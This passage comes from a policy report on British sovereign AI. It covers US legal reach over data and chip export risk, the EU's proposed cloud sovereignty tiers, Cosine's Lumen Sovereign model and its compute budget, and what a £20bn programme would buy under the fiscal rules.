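British control would also require people in Britain who can repair the system. The UK government expects a shortage of 10,400 semiconductor workers by 2030 if the industry grows by 7 per cent a year, with chip designers in especially short supply. A hospital needs different people, mainly engineers who can keep the service running without the supplier's help. These engineers would need security clearance for sensitive work.

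### How American law reaches data in Britain

The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities require US-based companies to hand over data they host, even if it is in another country. If investigators wanted a British bank's records from a Microsoft server in London, they could serve an order on Microsoft in the United States. Microsoft could challenge the order in an American court, but the investigators would not need a British court's permission.

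In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not. His answer is not evidence that Microsoft has handed over such data.

The British government seems not to have looked closely at the problem. In March 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that his department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for government data. He said Britain had reviewed American data-access laws before allowing certain transfers of personal data to the United States. But data-protection law covers only personal data, and a defence ministry must also protect information such as weapon designs.

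Encryption solves part of the problem. If the bank alone has the key, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted text. This works well for stored records but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process unencrypted text, which whoever runs the model may be able to see.

The CLOUD Act gives American authorities access to data, but to stop a service they would have to use other powers, such as export controls or sanctions. According to the House of Lords Library, American companies that provide services to sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court risk fines and prison sentences. Turobov adds that cloud companies reserve the right in their terms of use to end access in line with US foreign policy.

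British ownership reduces this exposure but does not remove it. A British company with offices or customers in the United States may also come under American jurisdiction, and it would have a strong commercial reason to comply. The least exposed supplier would be one with no American business, but that requirement rules out many of the large firms that could build a national system.

### A British data centre full of Nvidia chips

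Suppose a British company owns a data centre in Leeds with 10,000 Nvidia chips. It employs its own engineers, uses open-source cloud software and has a copy of a British model on site. The US government then bans all exports of AI chips, parts and related software to Britain. The US began restricting sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in 2022, so such a ban is possible, though a ban on an ally would be far more drastic.

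The hospital's letters are sorted as usual the next morning, and the damage comes later. The chips can run without Nvidia's permission, assuming they have no hidden off switch and the company avoided software with licences that expire.

| What stops | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | None | The data centre can't expand or modernise |
| Spare parts | None while stocks last | Capacity shrinks as chips fail |
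| Software updates | None | Security flaws stay open, and newer models may not run |
| Help from Nvidia's engineers | None unless something is already broken | Difficult repairs take longer or become impossible |

If 5 per cent of the working chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 8,600 would be left after three years. With 1,000 spares in a storeroom, the company could keep all 10,000 places filled for two years. The spares would add a tenth to its bill for chips. (These figures are invented, and real failure rates depend on the chips and how hard they work.)

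Missing software updates could become a problem sooner. If someone discovers a serious flaw in Nvidia's software a month into the ban, the company can't install the official fix. An air-gapped defence system could probably run without it for a while, but the hospital's system is more exposed because it has to receive letters from GPs.

ai@cam contrasts AI with physical manufacturing, where foreign suppliers can't cut a country off remotely and instantly. That is a good description of a rented model. A data centre that Britain already owns behaves more like a factory, and a ban would give ministers months or years to respond.

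Sanctions on the British company would be worse than a ban on chips. American banks and software suppliers would have to stop dealing with it, and others might do so as a precaution. The model would still run, but the company might struggle to pay its staff.

Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign UK Industry Coalition* promises a capability with "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", trained entirely in Britain on Isambard-AI. Taken literally, this is wrong, because HPE, an American company, built Isambard-AI with Nvidia chips, and Cosine's customers will probably need more foreign equipment to run Lumen Sovereign. The promise is reasonable if it means that no foreign company could switch off the finished model.

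### Europe's proposed ownership test

The European Union may soon write a definition of sovereignty into law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) was still only a proposal on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). It would sort the cloud companies that supply public bodies into four levels, which the law firm Covington explains on its blog, in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The main requirements are:

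1. The provider keeps its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU. If a non-EU company controls it, it must guarantee that it does not have to tell a foreign government about security flaws that nobody has yet exploited.
2. Everyone and everything involved in running the service is in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must also take measures to keep the service going, block foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
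3. The provider is owned and controlled in the EU, or in a country that the Commission has formally recognised as meeting its conditions.
4. The provider is owned and controlled in the EU, with no exception for recognised countries. Nobody outside the EU may control the development or maintenance of its software.

Almost every cloud company selling to the public sector would have to reach level 1. Governments would assess the risks in areas such as health care, energy and defence and decide which services needed a higher level.

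Ownership becomes decisive only at level 3, but many American companies may be unable to meet level 2 because they must obey American sanctions even if their servers and staff are in Frankfurt. To be recognised under level 3, a country must also be unable to compel cloud providers to disrupt their services. The United States seems unlikely to qualify after the June ban on Anthropic's models.

As Inside Global Tech describes the levels, even the strictest one covers foreign software but not where the chips come from. If the data centre in Leeds were moved to Lyon and sold to a French company, it could apparently reach level 4 with 10,000 Nvidia chips inside. The omission is probably deliberate, since a rule against foreign chips would leave Europe with almost no AI data centres.

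Critics attack the proposal from both sides. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from the American law and economics research centre ICLE, argues that Europe can't realistically insulate itself from foreign law, owners and supply chains for the AI it most needs. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) predicts that the rules would probably preserve the status quo instead of helping open-source European suppliers grow. Both could be right if officials found the top levels impractical and put most services in the bottom one.

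A domestic supplier can also come under foreign ownership. In May the Dutch authorities blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, the Dutch company that runs the cloud behind the Netherlands' digital identity system (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). The sale would have made Solvinity American-owned even if its servers had stayed where they were.

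Cohere, a Canadian firm that calls itself the world's leading sovereign AI company, is also hard to classify by nationality. It is merging with Aleph Alpha of Germany and will have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, but Cohere's shareholders will own about 90 per cent of the merged company. It could count as German by location but almost certainly not by ownership.

### Who would qualify for the £20bn

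The letter may contain a rule on who could receive the money, but neither Koopman nor Woollacott reports one. Woollacott writes of "sovereign British AI compute", which may or may not include an American company's data centre in Kent.

A strict ownership test would exclude Leonardo, Telefónica Tech, HPE and Sopra Steria, which have foreign parents. It would probably also exclude PA Consulting, because the American engineering group Jacobs bought a majority of it in 2021. BT is a British company listed in London, but the Indian group Bharti agreed in 2024 to buy just under a quarter of its shares, so officials would have to decide whether a large foreign minority stake mattered. They would also need up-to-date share registers. Under a simple majority rule, BT and Kainos should pass, and Cosine probably would too, depending on its investors.

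There is a good case for letting trusted foreign firms take part. Leonardo already builds military helicopters in Yeovil, so it would be odd not to trust it with a data centre. Excluding foreign firms would slow the programme and leave fewer bidders, which usually raises prices.

British companies also want this kind of openness from others. The trade body techUK argues in *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) that the EU's proposal treats a company's nationality as a guide to its trustworthiness. It estimates that exclusion from the top levels would cost the British economy between £19.55bn and £22.34bn over five years, about as much as the signatories want the government to invest. techUK lobbies for companies that would lose this business, so its estimate may be too high. But the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Велика Британія наполягає на виключенні з нових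 правил ЄС щодо технологічного суверенітету* that the British government has also objected to the location requirement and the limits on foreign ownership. BT and Nscale are among the companies that could lose work. Ministers would struggle to maintain that objection while excluding Leonardo and Sopra Steria at home.

Turobov would still reserve a growing share of public AI contracts outside defence for British-owned firms based in Britain. He wants them to have a dependable home market so that they invest and keep their staff. That is a reasonable industrial policy, but it is a separate aim from keeping hospitals running, and ministers should be clear which of the two they are paying for.

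A foreign firm's role matters more for resilience than where its shareholders live. If HPE sells servers to a British operator and trains the operator's engineers, it has little left to withdraw except parts and updates. Britain has much less control over the same servers if HPE runs them under a contract that the US government can interrupt. A sensible rule would therefore set fairly loose limits on who can sell equipment and much stricter limits on who can have administrative access to it.

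### Whether British chip design would shorten the dependence

Britain is good at designing chips. Arm has started producing its own general-purpose processor for AI agents, which works alongside specialised AI chips rather than replacing them. Fractile, which is developing chips for running AI models, announced a £165m funding round in May 2026. Lumai, a University of Oxford spinout, is working on processors that calculate with light. Oriole Networks makes optical links between chips and expects a wider rollout in 2027.

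Britain has no factory that can make cutting-edge chips. Its large chip factories, run by multinationals such as Seagate and Vishay, specialise in other products, such as compound semiconductors and photonics (components that use light). TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States dominate the most advanced manufacturing, according to *UK Chip Plans an Appetizing Recipe* from CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA approves of Britain's decision not to build a rival, because it considers doing so an extraordinarily expensive gamble for a medium-sized economy. Even the whole £20bn might not pay for one, and spending it this way would leave nothing for data centres or models.

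Skill in chip design alone did little to protect the Chinese company Huawei from US export controls. By 2020 Huawei was designing advanced chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. The US government then extended its controls to chips made abroad for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The US could restrict British chips made in the same factories in the same way. The UK government plans partnerships to secure access to overseas factories, but a Taiwanese partner that uses American machines may not be free to honour its commitments.

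A British chip would help more with commercial problems. If Nvidia raised its prices or sent scarce chips to larger customers, data centres that could also use Fractile's chips would have an alternative, provided Fractile could get enough made. Fractile's chips are for running models, so British labs would still need Nvidia or one of its rivals for training. The government expects competitive hardware to take many years of sustained effort. A stockpile of spare Nvidia chips would be more useful against a sudden ban, and Britain could build one within the signatories' five years.

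## Whether a British lab can build a model that is good enough

A stockpile of chips is useless without a model to run on them. Cosine's Lumen Sovereign is the best available test of whether a British lab can build one, because Cosine has published its design, compute budget and timetable. The model is unfinished, so the evidence is mostly plans and Cosine's earlier products.

### How Cosine is building Lumen Sovereign

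Lumen Sovereign is a mixture-of-experts model. Its network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). The roadmap in Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives a likely design of 192 to 256 experts, six of which process each token. The model would have a trillion parameters but use only 49.2 billion of them for each token, so it would take far less computation to run than a model that used them all.

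In June Cosine said it would take a "known-good" architecture of this type and "upcycle" it to a larger size. Engineers usually do this by copying a trained model's experts and training the bigger network until the copies learn different things. Cosine then plans to train the model on good examples of coding work, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds.

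About a third of the compute is for software engineering. The rest is for broader uses, such as simulating cyber attacks, investigating money-laundering alerts and coordinating clinical trials.

Reinforcement learning suits software best because a computer can check code by running tests. Alistair Pullen, Cosine's chief executive, explained the method in a July interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why a Nation Can't Outsource Its Frontier AI* (2026). Bad code can pass a test, so Cosine sometimes compares the model's work with a human programmer's and holds back part of the reward if the model wrote hundreds of unnecessary lines. Cosine is also trying to identify which decisions in a long attempt led to success, so that the model learns more from each hour of computing.

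Cyber security allows similar checks, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. Legal answers can't be checked this way, and Pullen said he didn't know how to solve that problem. Money-laundering alerts are probably in between, because banks have records of how past cases ended. Much of the compute will therefore go to subjects in which Cosine has less experience and can't check the model's answers as easily.

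### Whose weights it starts from

Press reports in June gave the impression that Cosine was starting from nothing. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) reported that Cosine would build the model "from scratch", and The Next Web used the same phrase. Tech.eu reported that Cosine was not adapting an existing open-source checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model).

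This could fit with Cosine's own account if Cosine borrowed only another model's design, or if it trained a small model itself and then enlarged it. But Cosine's June post mentions "continual pre-training", which normally means further training of existing weights, and Pullen used almost the same words in July. Cosine is probably starting from existing weights, but none of these accounts identifies them.

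Suitable foreign weights were available. According to its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Base 2512* is a French mixture-of-experts model that uses 41 billion parameters for each token. It can take in 256,000 tokens at once, the same as Cosine's planned model, and its licence allows commercial use and modification. There is no public evidence that Cosine used it, and other open-weight models might also have been suitable.

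A foreign government could not switch off a model that Cosine built on downloaded foreign weights. But Cosine could fully account only for its own share of the training, which would matter to a defence ministry that wanted to know everything the model had learned from. A success would show that a British lab could improve a large model, which is easier than creating one.

### How far 500,000 GPU hours goes

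Cosine's allocation is 500,000 hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips. Isambard-AI has 5,448 of them, so the whole machine could supply those hours in just under four days. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training makes effective use of 40 per cent of that:

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

Cosine also uses some private computing, and a less precise number format could speed up the calculations, so the true total may be somewhat higher.

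By a common rule of thumb, pre-training, the first and broadest stage, takes six operations per active parameter per token. Cosine's whole allocation would therefore be enough to pre-train a model with 49.2 billion active parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Pullen suggests that the leading labs use around 30 trillion. This is another reason to think Cosine is building on someone else's pre-training.

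Nobody outside Anthropic knows the size of its models. Pullen guesses that Opus has about 150 billion active parameters, a figure he takes from a blog post that compared response times. The table uses his guesses and adds a hypothetical larger model to allow for newer systems.

| Training | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of Cosine's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine's full allocation | 49.2 billion | 2.4 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | 1 |
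| A model of Lumen Sovereign's size, from scratch | 49.2 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 12 |
| A model like Opus | 150 billion | 30 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 38 |
| A larger frontier model (invented figures) | 300 billion | 60 trillion | 1 × 10^26 | 150 |

These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, on which the leading labs also spend heavily, so the real gap is probably wider. It is still much smaller than the gap in total spending, because OpenAI and Anthropic need vast data centres to answer their customers' requests. Cosine licenses its models, and most of its customers run them on machines they own or rent.

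On these assumptions, Isambard-AI could pre-train a model like Opus in a little under five months if it did nothing else. So Britain already has a public machine that could attempt something close to a recent frontier model. Ministers would have to turn away every university and every other startup during the training run, and the resulting model might be poor. Pullen says his own project doesn't leave "a huge amount of room for error".

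A lab with Cosine's allocation could also choose a smaller design. The American startup Arcee AI, which was also short of time and compute, built a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Cosine's allocation could train a model with that many active parameters from scratch on about 9 trillion tokens. On a larger scale, Mistral AI trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips, according to its *Mistral 3* announcement. Those chips would use up 500,000 GPU-hours in a week.

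More compute would not solve all of Cosine's problems. Pullen thinks a lab will struggle to match Opus unless its model has at least as many active parameters, and Lumen Sovereign has about a third as many. He says developers of open models keep the number down because customers have to run the models on their own chips, which may sit idle for much of the day. Cosine's customers are in the same position.

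Memory is another limit. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model would leave little room for the documents it was processing. Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* also promises a version with 200 billion parameters, whose weights could fit on two of those chips. This smaller version would be much more practical for a hospital's standby system, though presumably less capable.

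### Good enough for which job

By this arithmetic, Lumen Sovereign is very unlikely to match the best American models in every area. Many of Cosine's intended customers don't need it to. If security rules prevent a defence contractor from using an American model over the internet, the contractor will compare Lumen Sovereign with a downloaded model, or with having no AI at all.

Yang Li, Cosine's chief operating officer, told Biggs (2026), in *Cosine COO*, that some of a defence contractor's aircraft were out of use because parts of their avionics ran on Fortran, which very few engineers could still read. A model that reads old Fortran well could help get those aircraft flying even if it is mediocre at everything else, although someone would still have to check its work carefully.

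A bank can set its own standard for models used in money-laundering checks. It can run several models on alerts its investigators have already resolved, count the criminals each misses and work out what the extra human checking would cost. The British model is good enough if that cost is acceptable.

Using a weaker model is riskier in cyber defence, because how good the model needs to be depends on what the attackers have. If a model finds 90 per cent of the flaws in a power company's software, a criminal with a better model could still find one of the rest. Cosine has made cyber defence a priority, but it is the use where being a year behind the frontier could do the most damage.

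### What Cosine's tests show

Cosine has a record in specialised coding. Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) describes Cosine's platform as supporting more than 38 programming languages, including old ones used in defence and finance. The Next Web reported that Cosine's models had beaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's on "independent benchmarks" for two years running, but did not name the benchmarks or say who had run them.

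Cosine itself ran the most detailed recent tests. In May, Cosine's *Introducing Lumen Outpost* presented scores for its current coding model on three new internal benchmarks:

- On Niche-Bench, which covers 13 programming languages, Outpost scored 53.9 per cent and came first or joint first in nine of them.
- On Slop-Bench, which measures whether code is easy to maintain, it came first with 25.4 per cent.
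- On Vibe-Bench, which measures how well the model works with people, it scored 29.4 per cent and did not come first.

Cosine designed these tests around the same three qualities it had trained Outpost to improve, so a good result was likely. It compared Outpost with two models from OpenAI, one from Google and one from China, but none from Anthropic. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5, the better of its two models in the comparison.

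The tests are better evidence of what Cosine's training adds. Outpost is a fine-tuned version of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the model card for Cosine's *Lumen Outpost*. Cosine's *New Lumen Outpost is live* reports that Kimi solved 63.6 per cent of the Java problems within three attempts, GPT-5.5 solved 72 per cent and Outpost solved 76.5 per cent. If those scores hold up, a small British team took a downloaded model from well behind an American one to slightly ahead of it on a narrow task.

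In April Tech.eu called Cosine's product the only complete sovereign coding platform "built, owned, and operated entirely in Britain". That can't be true of Outpost if "built" includes making the model, because most of that work went into Kimi, which was developed outside Britain.

Li claims that Cosine's models are twice as good as frontier models in some old programming languages, including COBOL and Ada. A defence contractor could easily test this on its own code. If a few of Cosine's partners did so and published the results, ministers would learn more than they can from Cosine's benchmarks.

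### Staff, money and the deadline

Even a narrow success would be difficult for such a small company. A press article listed in Cosine's *Newsroom*, about whether "a 30-person start-up" can build Britain's answer to OpenAI, puts the money Cosine has raised at "just $15mn". That is nearly twice the $8m reported in June, so either Cosine raised more over the summer or the two figures were calculated differently.

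Compute may not be the company's scarcest resource. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the 500,000 hours would cost $1.5m, which it could just about afford with $15m. It would find it much harder to pay for the failed experiments that normally come before a successful run, and for experienced researchers whom American labs also want to hire. Pullen said he would like to do far more reinforcement learning than his compute allows.

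Another problem is that Cosine has almost no data on how its customers use its models, because they run them on closed networks. It learns mainly from its own employees. Anthropic can see how huge numbers of people use its coding tools every day, although Pullen doesn't know whether it trains on what they type. Cosine's privacy appeals to defence ministries but makes its models harder to improve. The coalition partners can partly compensate by describing the tasks they need done.

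Lumen Sovereign also appears to be running slightly late. In July Cosine aimed to complete it by the end of 2026. On its website, Cosine now promises early access for coalition members in the fourth quarter and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. It could still meet the original target by finishing training in December, then start selling in January, but in early December it was still calling Lumen Sovereign its "planned" model. The roadmap doesn't show which stages are complete.

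The model's size has also changed. Li told Biggs in July that Cosine was training a model with 1.35 trillion parameters, but the company now advertises one trillion on its website. Designs often change during development, and a delay of a few months would be normal. A bigger concern for the signatories is that a model finished in early 2027 will soon need a successor, which will require another large allocation of compute.

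Another British lab, the University of Cambridge spinout Flower Labs, launched a model in September that it pitched as an alternative to those of the Silicon Valley giants, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The claim that the model is "competitive" needs the same independent testing as Cosine's scores. A government that wanted a British model would be wise to test both companies' models before giving either company a long contract.

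### Downloading a model instead

A British organisation that wants a model it can keep doesn't have to wait for Cosine. By December 2026 it could download Mistral Large 4 from France, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China or Ergo from Amazon and run any of them on machines in Britain. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, the same as Lumen Sovereign.

These models are useful but behind the frontier. The Rundown AI reported in December that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Lumen Sovereign has to beat existing models like these on its customers' own work to justify the cost of making it.

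Liu (2026), in *Sovereign AI is no longer a nice to have*, argues that open-source models make sovereignty more achievable. Liu also notes that the price of American AI is pushing Western companies towards downloadable Chinese models.

Researchers at Imperial College London and the information company Thomson Reuters are also trying to improve open models for particular kinds of work. They have been working on "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. In Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, Jonathan Richard Schwarz of Thomson Reuters dismisses the traditional approach of training from scratch: "With a billion dollars, that might just produce something that is competitive." He is promoting his own alternative, but Cosine seems to have reached a similar conclusion about cost. Cosine also faces the problem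 of catastrophic forgetting, and has planned a training stage to help Lumen Sovereign keep its skill at coding and using tools.

Downloaded models have political risks of their own. According to the University of Surrey white paper, the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' access to Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same and Britain agreed, British organisations could lose Kimi as a fallback, and Cosine might have to withdraw Outpost. Lumen Sovereign would be safer only if it didn't start from Chinese weights, so ministers have good reason to ask Cosine where its weights came from.

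A French model avoids that problem, and Mistral Large 4 is probably the sensible fallback for most organisations today. The better argument for a British lab is that if foreign developers stopped publishing their weights, Britain would need people who knew how to retrain the last good model they had released. People can learn that only by working on large models. A country could fund such a team for far less than it would cost to compete with OpenAI.

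### Pooling effort in Europe

Many European countries have tried to build their own models, with discouraging results. In *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, Kostanic (2026) interviewed Piotr Sankowski, director of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, about national silos and duplicated research. Kostanic also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, between 2022 and mid-2026, the EU had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 72 per cent.

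If each of the 35 national projects had the same compute as Cosine, together they would have about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. By Pullen's guesses, that is nearly enough to pre-train one model like Opus. If the projects worked separately, they would instead produce 35 models, all far behind Opus.

Sankowski is one of 59 entrepreneurs and scientists behind The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter to EU leaders dated 15 October. They want the EU and its member states to jointly fund elite AI institutions with access to world-class compute. They also want a dedicated share of the EU's 2028–2034 budget to go to AI, and for governments to act as "anchor customers" for European technology. The British signatories ask for similar public buying but want a national programme.

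The European plan would not help Britain soon, because its main funding would start in 2028. Britain is outside the EU, so ministers would have to negotiate entry and probably pay for it. British labs might then be competing for a minority share of the work.

The number of failed national models does not prove that Cosine will fail, either. A model built to hold good conversations in a smaller European language, or to repair Fortran on a closed network, may be useful without competing with OpenAI's. But those 35 projects are a warning to any government that expects a modest national budget to buy a frontier model.

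## What £20bn would buy and whether the public finances allow it

Twenty billion pounds is far more than any of those national projects had, but the signatories do not appear to have published a breakdown. Neither Woollacott nor Koopman gives an amount for any item, so readers have to use other figures to estimate what taxpayers would pay and how much computing capacity Britain would get.

### How each form of support reaches the public accounts

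Two fiscal rules limit what the chancellor can spend. The stability rule requires the government's income to cover its day-to-day spending, such as salaries and rent, in 2029-30. The investment rule requires the public sector's net financial liabilities to be falling as a share of GDP in the same year. Net financial liabilities are roughly what the public sector owes minus the financial assets it holds, which include loans and shares but not buildings or computers.

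Direct investment is the simplest case. If the government borrows £1bn to build a data centre, its net financial liabilities rise by £1bn. The £1bn doesn't count as day-to-day spending, but the interest on it does, and so does depreciation, the value the equipment loses each year.

If the government instead uses the £1bn to lend to a private data-centre company or buy its shares, it gets a financial asset worth about as much as it borrowed, so its net financial liabilities hardly change at first. If the company fails, the loss appears in the public accounts later. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, warns in *Forecasting public financial institutions* that ministers may choose loans and shares because they look better under the rule, even when they are not the best value for money.

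Under a procurement guarantee, the government pays nothing until the supplier delivers, and how the spending is classified then depends on what it bought. Chips count as investment, but a subscription to a model or rented time in a data centre is usually day-to-day spending. The support that looks cheapest when ministers announce it could therefore put the most pressure on the stability rule, which covers day-to-day spending and has less room than the investment rule.

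The state already has budgets for loans, shares and guarantees (promises to repay a lender if a borrower can't). The OBR's *Balance sheet impacts of the 2025 spending review* puts the allocation for departments' loans and shareholdings at £26.4bn over five years, more than half of it for the energy and housing departments, and the limit on guarantees at £88bn, of which £70bn is for UK Export Finance, which supports exporters. A large AI programme would need new money or money taken from these other uses.

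The table shows how far the cash cost could fall below £20bn. The split is invented.

| Form of support | Headline amount | State's cash over five years | What the state still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment | £6bn | £6bn | Chips that date quickly and data centres with too few users |
| Co-investment, half of it private | £8bn | £4bn | Losing its £4bn stake |
| Procurement guarantees | £6bn | £2bn | Owing another £4bn when suppliers deliver |
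| Total | £20bn | £12bn | |

The cash cost over the first five years is £12bn, or £2.4bn a year, because private investors contribute £4bn and most of the guaranteed purchases come after the fifth year. But the state has committed £16bn in total, some of it for products that may be out of date when they arrive. The OBR notes that financial guarantees are riskier when they go to only a few companies. The same would be true of procurement guarantees for British models, since Britain has so few developers. If the signatories want the whole £20bn from the state, with private money on top, co-investment no longer saves the state £4bn.

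### How much computing capacity £20bn would buy

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus in the US costs about $41bn, including the chips. That is about £30bn at an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, so £20bn would buy around 660 megawatts.

The broker Bernstein puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at between $34.6bn and $39.5bn, depending on the type of chip, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44bn per gigawatt of server power, which excludes the electricity used for cooling. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth to electricity use, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, Epoch AI's figure falls to about $37bn per gigawatt of the site's total power.

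Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gives a much higher figure of $60bn to $80bn, quoted in The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. Bernstein thought an earlier gap of this kind probably arose because Nvidia was looking ahead to future generations of chips, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Those chips should also do more work for each unit of electricity, so a higher price per gigawatt doesn't necessarily mean less computing for the money.

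| Source of estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Capacity for £20bn |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, reported by 金融界 | £26bn to £29bn | 680 to 780MW |
| Epoch AI, adjusted for cooling | £27bn | 740MW |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | £30bn | 660MW |
| Huang, quoted in The Daily Star | £44bn to £59bn | 340 to 450MW |

Nebius's British expansion allows a rough check. The company pledged £1.7bn to expand to 65 megawatts, which works out at about £26bn per gigawatt. The true cost per gigawatt is probably higher, because the 65 megawatts may include capacity that Nebius already had.

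A 200-megawatt campus holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. Each rack has 72 chips, so 660 megawatts would run roughly 277,000. That is about 50 times as many as Isambard-AI has, and the new chips are also faster. On the assumptions used earlier, Isambard-AI would need almost five months to pre-train a model like Opus. The new chips could in theory do it in about three days, but would probably take longer if they were spread across several sites.

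The 277,000 chips could also run about 35,000 copies of a finished model the size of Lumen Sovereign, at eight chips a copy. If each copy served 50 people at once (an invented figure), about 1.7 million people could use the model at the same time. Britain's hospitals, banks and ministries would probably need much less capacity than this to get through an emergency.

The government estimates that the whole economy will need 6 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about £180bn at Van Nieuwerburgh's price, nine times what the signatories want. The £20bn therefore looks generous for a national fallback but small for a programme to supply British industry. Which one the signatories mean depends on what they count as "strategic industry".

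### Electricity, grid connections and new chips

All these estimates assume that the whole £20bn goes on building and equipping data centres, so electricity would be an extra cost. Fazal (2026), in *1 GW AI Data Center Electricity Consumption and Cost*, calculates that one gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which costs about $876m at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 660 megawatts would cost about £430m a year. But Cavanaugh and Singer report that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America, which could bring the annual bill to around £1.3bn.

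If the £20bn also had to cover electricity, it would buy about 570 megawatts of capacity instead of 660, assuming that each data centre ran for half of the five years on average.

Replacing the chips and other IT equipment would cost even more than the electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of a data centre's cost to IT equipment, which would be nearly £14bn of the £20bn. If the equipment lasted five years and prices stayed the same, replacing it would cost about £2.7bn a year. With electricity, the total would be £4bn a year, as much as the programme's annual spending, and it would continue after the five years ended. Customers' fees might cover much of this, but only if the data centres attracted enough customers.

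A fallback would be cheaper to maintain than a data centre that competes for commercial customers. It can keep running a finished model on old chips for as long as they work, while a commercial data centre has to replace its chips sooner to keep up with rivals. Standby machines also use less electricity than busy ones.

Grid connections could delay the programme however large its budget. HM Treasury accepts that the grid "has not kept pace with demand", and Cavanaugh and Singer describe waits of up to fifteen years, three times the length of the programme. If the government bought chips before it had a connection, they would lose value in storage. Sites that already have a suitable power supply would be quicker, which may be one attraction of the three existing BT sites where BT and Nscale are building.

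Extra public money would do little to shorten the queue for grid connections. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that additional power infrastructure accounts for $0.4bn of the $8.2bn cost of a 200-megawatt campus, about a twentieth. The greater difficulty is getting permission and a place on the network. How much of the £20bn anyone could spend within five years may therefore depend on whether the government grants the signatories' requests on planning and energy.

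### How much room the fiscal rules leave

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, forecasts that in 2029-30 the government will meet the stability rule with £15bn to spare and the investment rule with £24bn to spare. Suppose the programme began in April 2027 and spent £4bn a year.

If the government spent the whole £4bn on building data centres, it would use a sixth of the £24bn. Only spending in 2029-30 would count directly, because the investment rule concerns whether liabilities are falling in that year. If the government spent the £4bn on rented computing and subscriptions instead, it would use more than a quarter of the £15bn.

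Even a programme consisting entirely of investment would use some of the headroom under the stability rule. By the middle of 2029-30 the government would have borrowed about £10bn, costing £500m a year at an interest rate of 5 per cent. Two-thirds of the borrowed money would have gone on equipment that lost a fifth of its value each year, adding £1.4bn of annual depreciation. Interest and depreciation would together come to nearly £2bn a year, before electricity or staff.

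The rules therefore allow a programme of this size, though with little to spare. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the stability rule at only 56 per cent, and says a margin of about £25bn would raise it to 60 per cent. Judging by those figures, £4bn of extra day-to-day spending would lower the chance by less than two percentage points.

The margins could also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. Since the pandemic, the OBR has revised its forecast of borrowing three years ahead by an average of £18bn, more than the whole £15bn. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates could add £16bn to borrowing.

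Other departments want the money too. The OBR calculates that the government would have to spend another £11bn in 2031-32 just to stop day-to-day budgets outside its protected areas from falling in real terms. Ministers have also promised higher defence spending and an expansion of social care. HM Treasury says that all policies in the October Budget are fully funded over the forecast period. If Healey applied that standard to an AI programme, he would have to raise taxes or cut other spending.

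Healey has a large investment budget to draw on. The government plans to invest over £120bn more in this parliament than its predecessor had planned, and £20bn is about a sixth of that. He could move some of the money to AI without breaking either fiscal rule, but he would have to drop some projects in other departments.

### Comparing like with like

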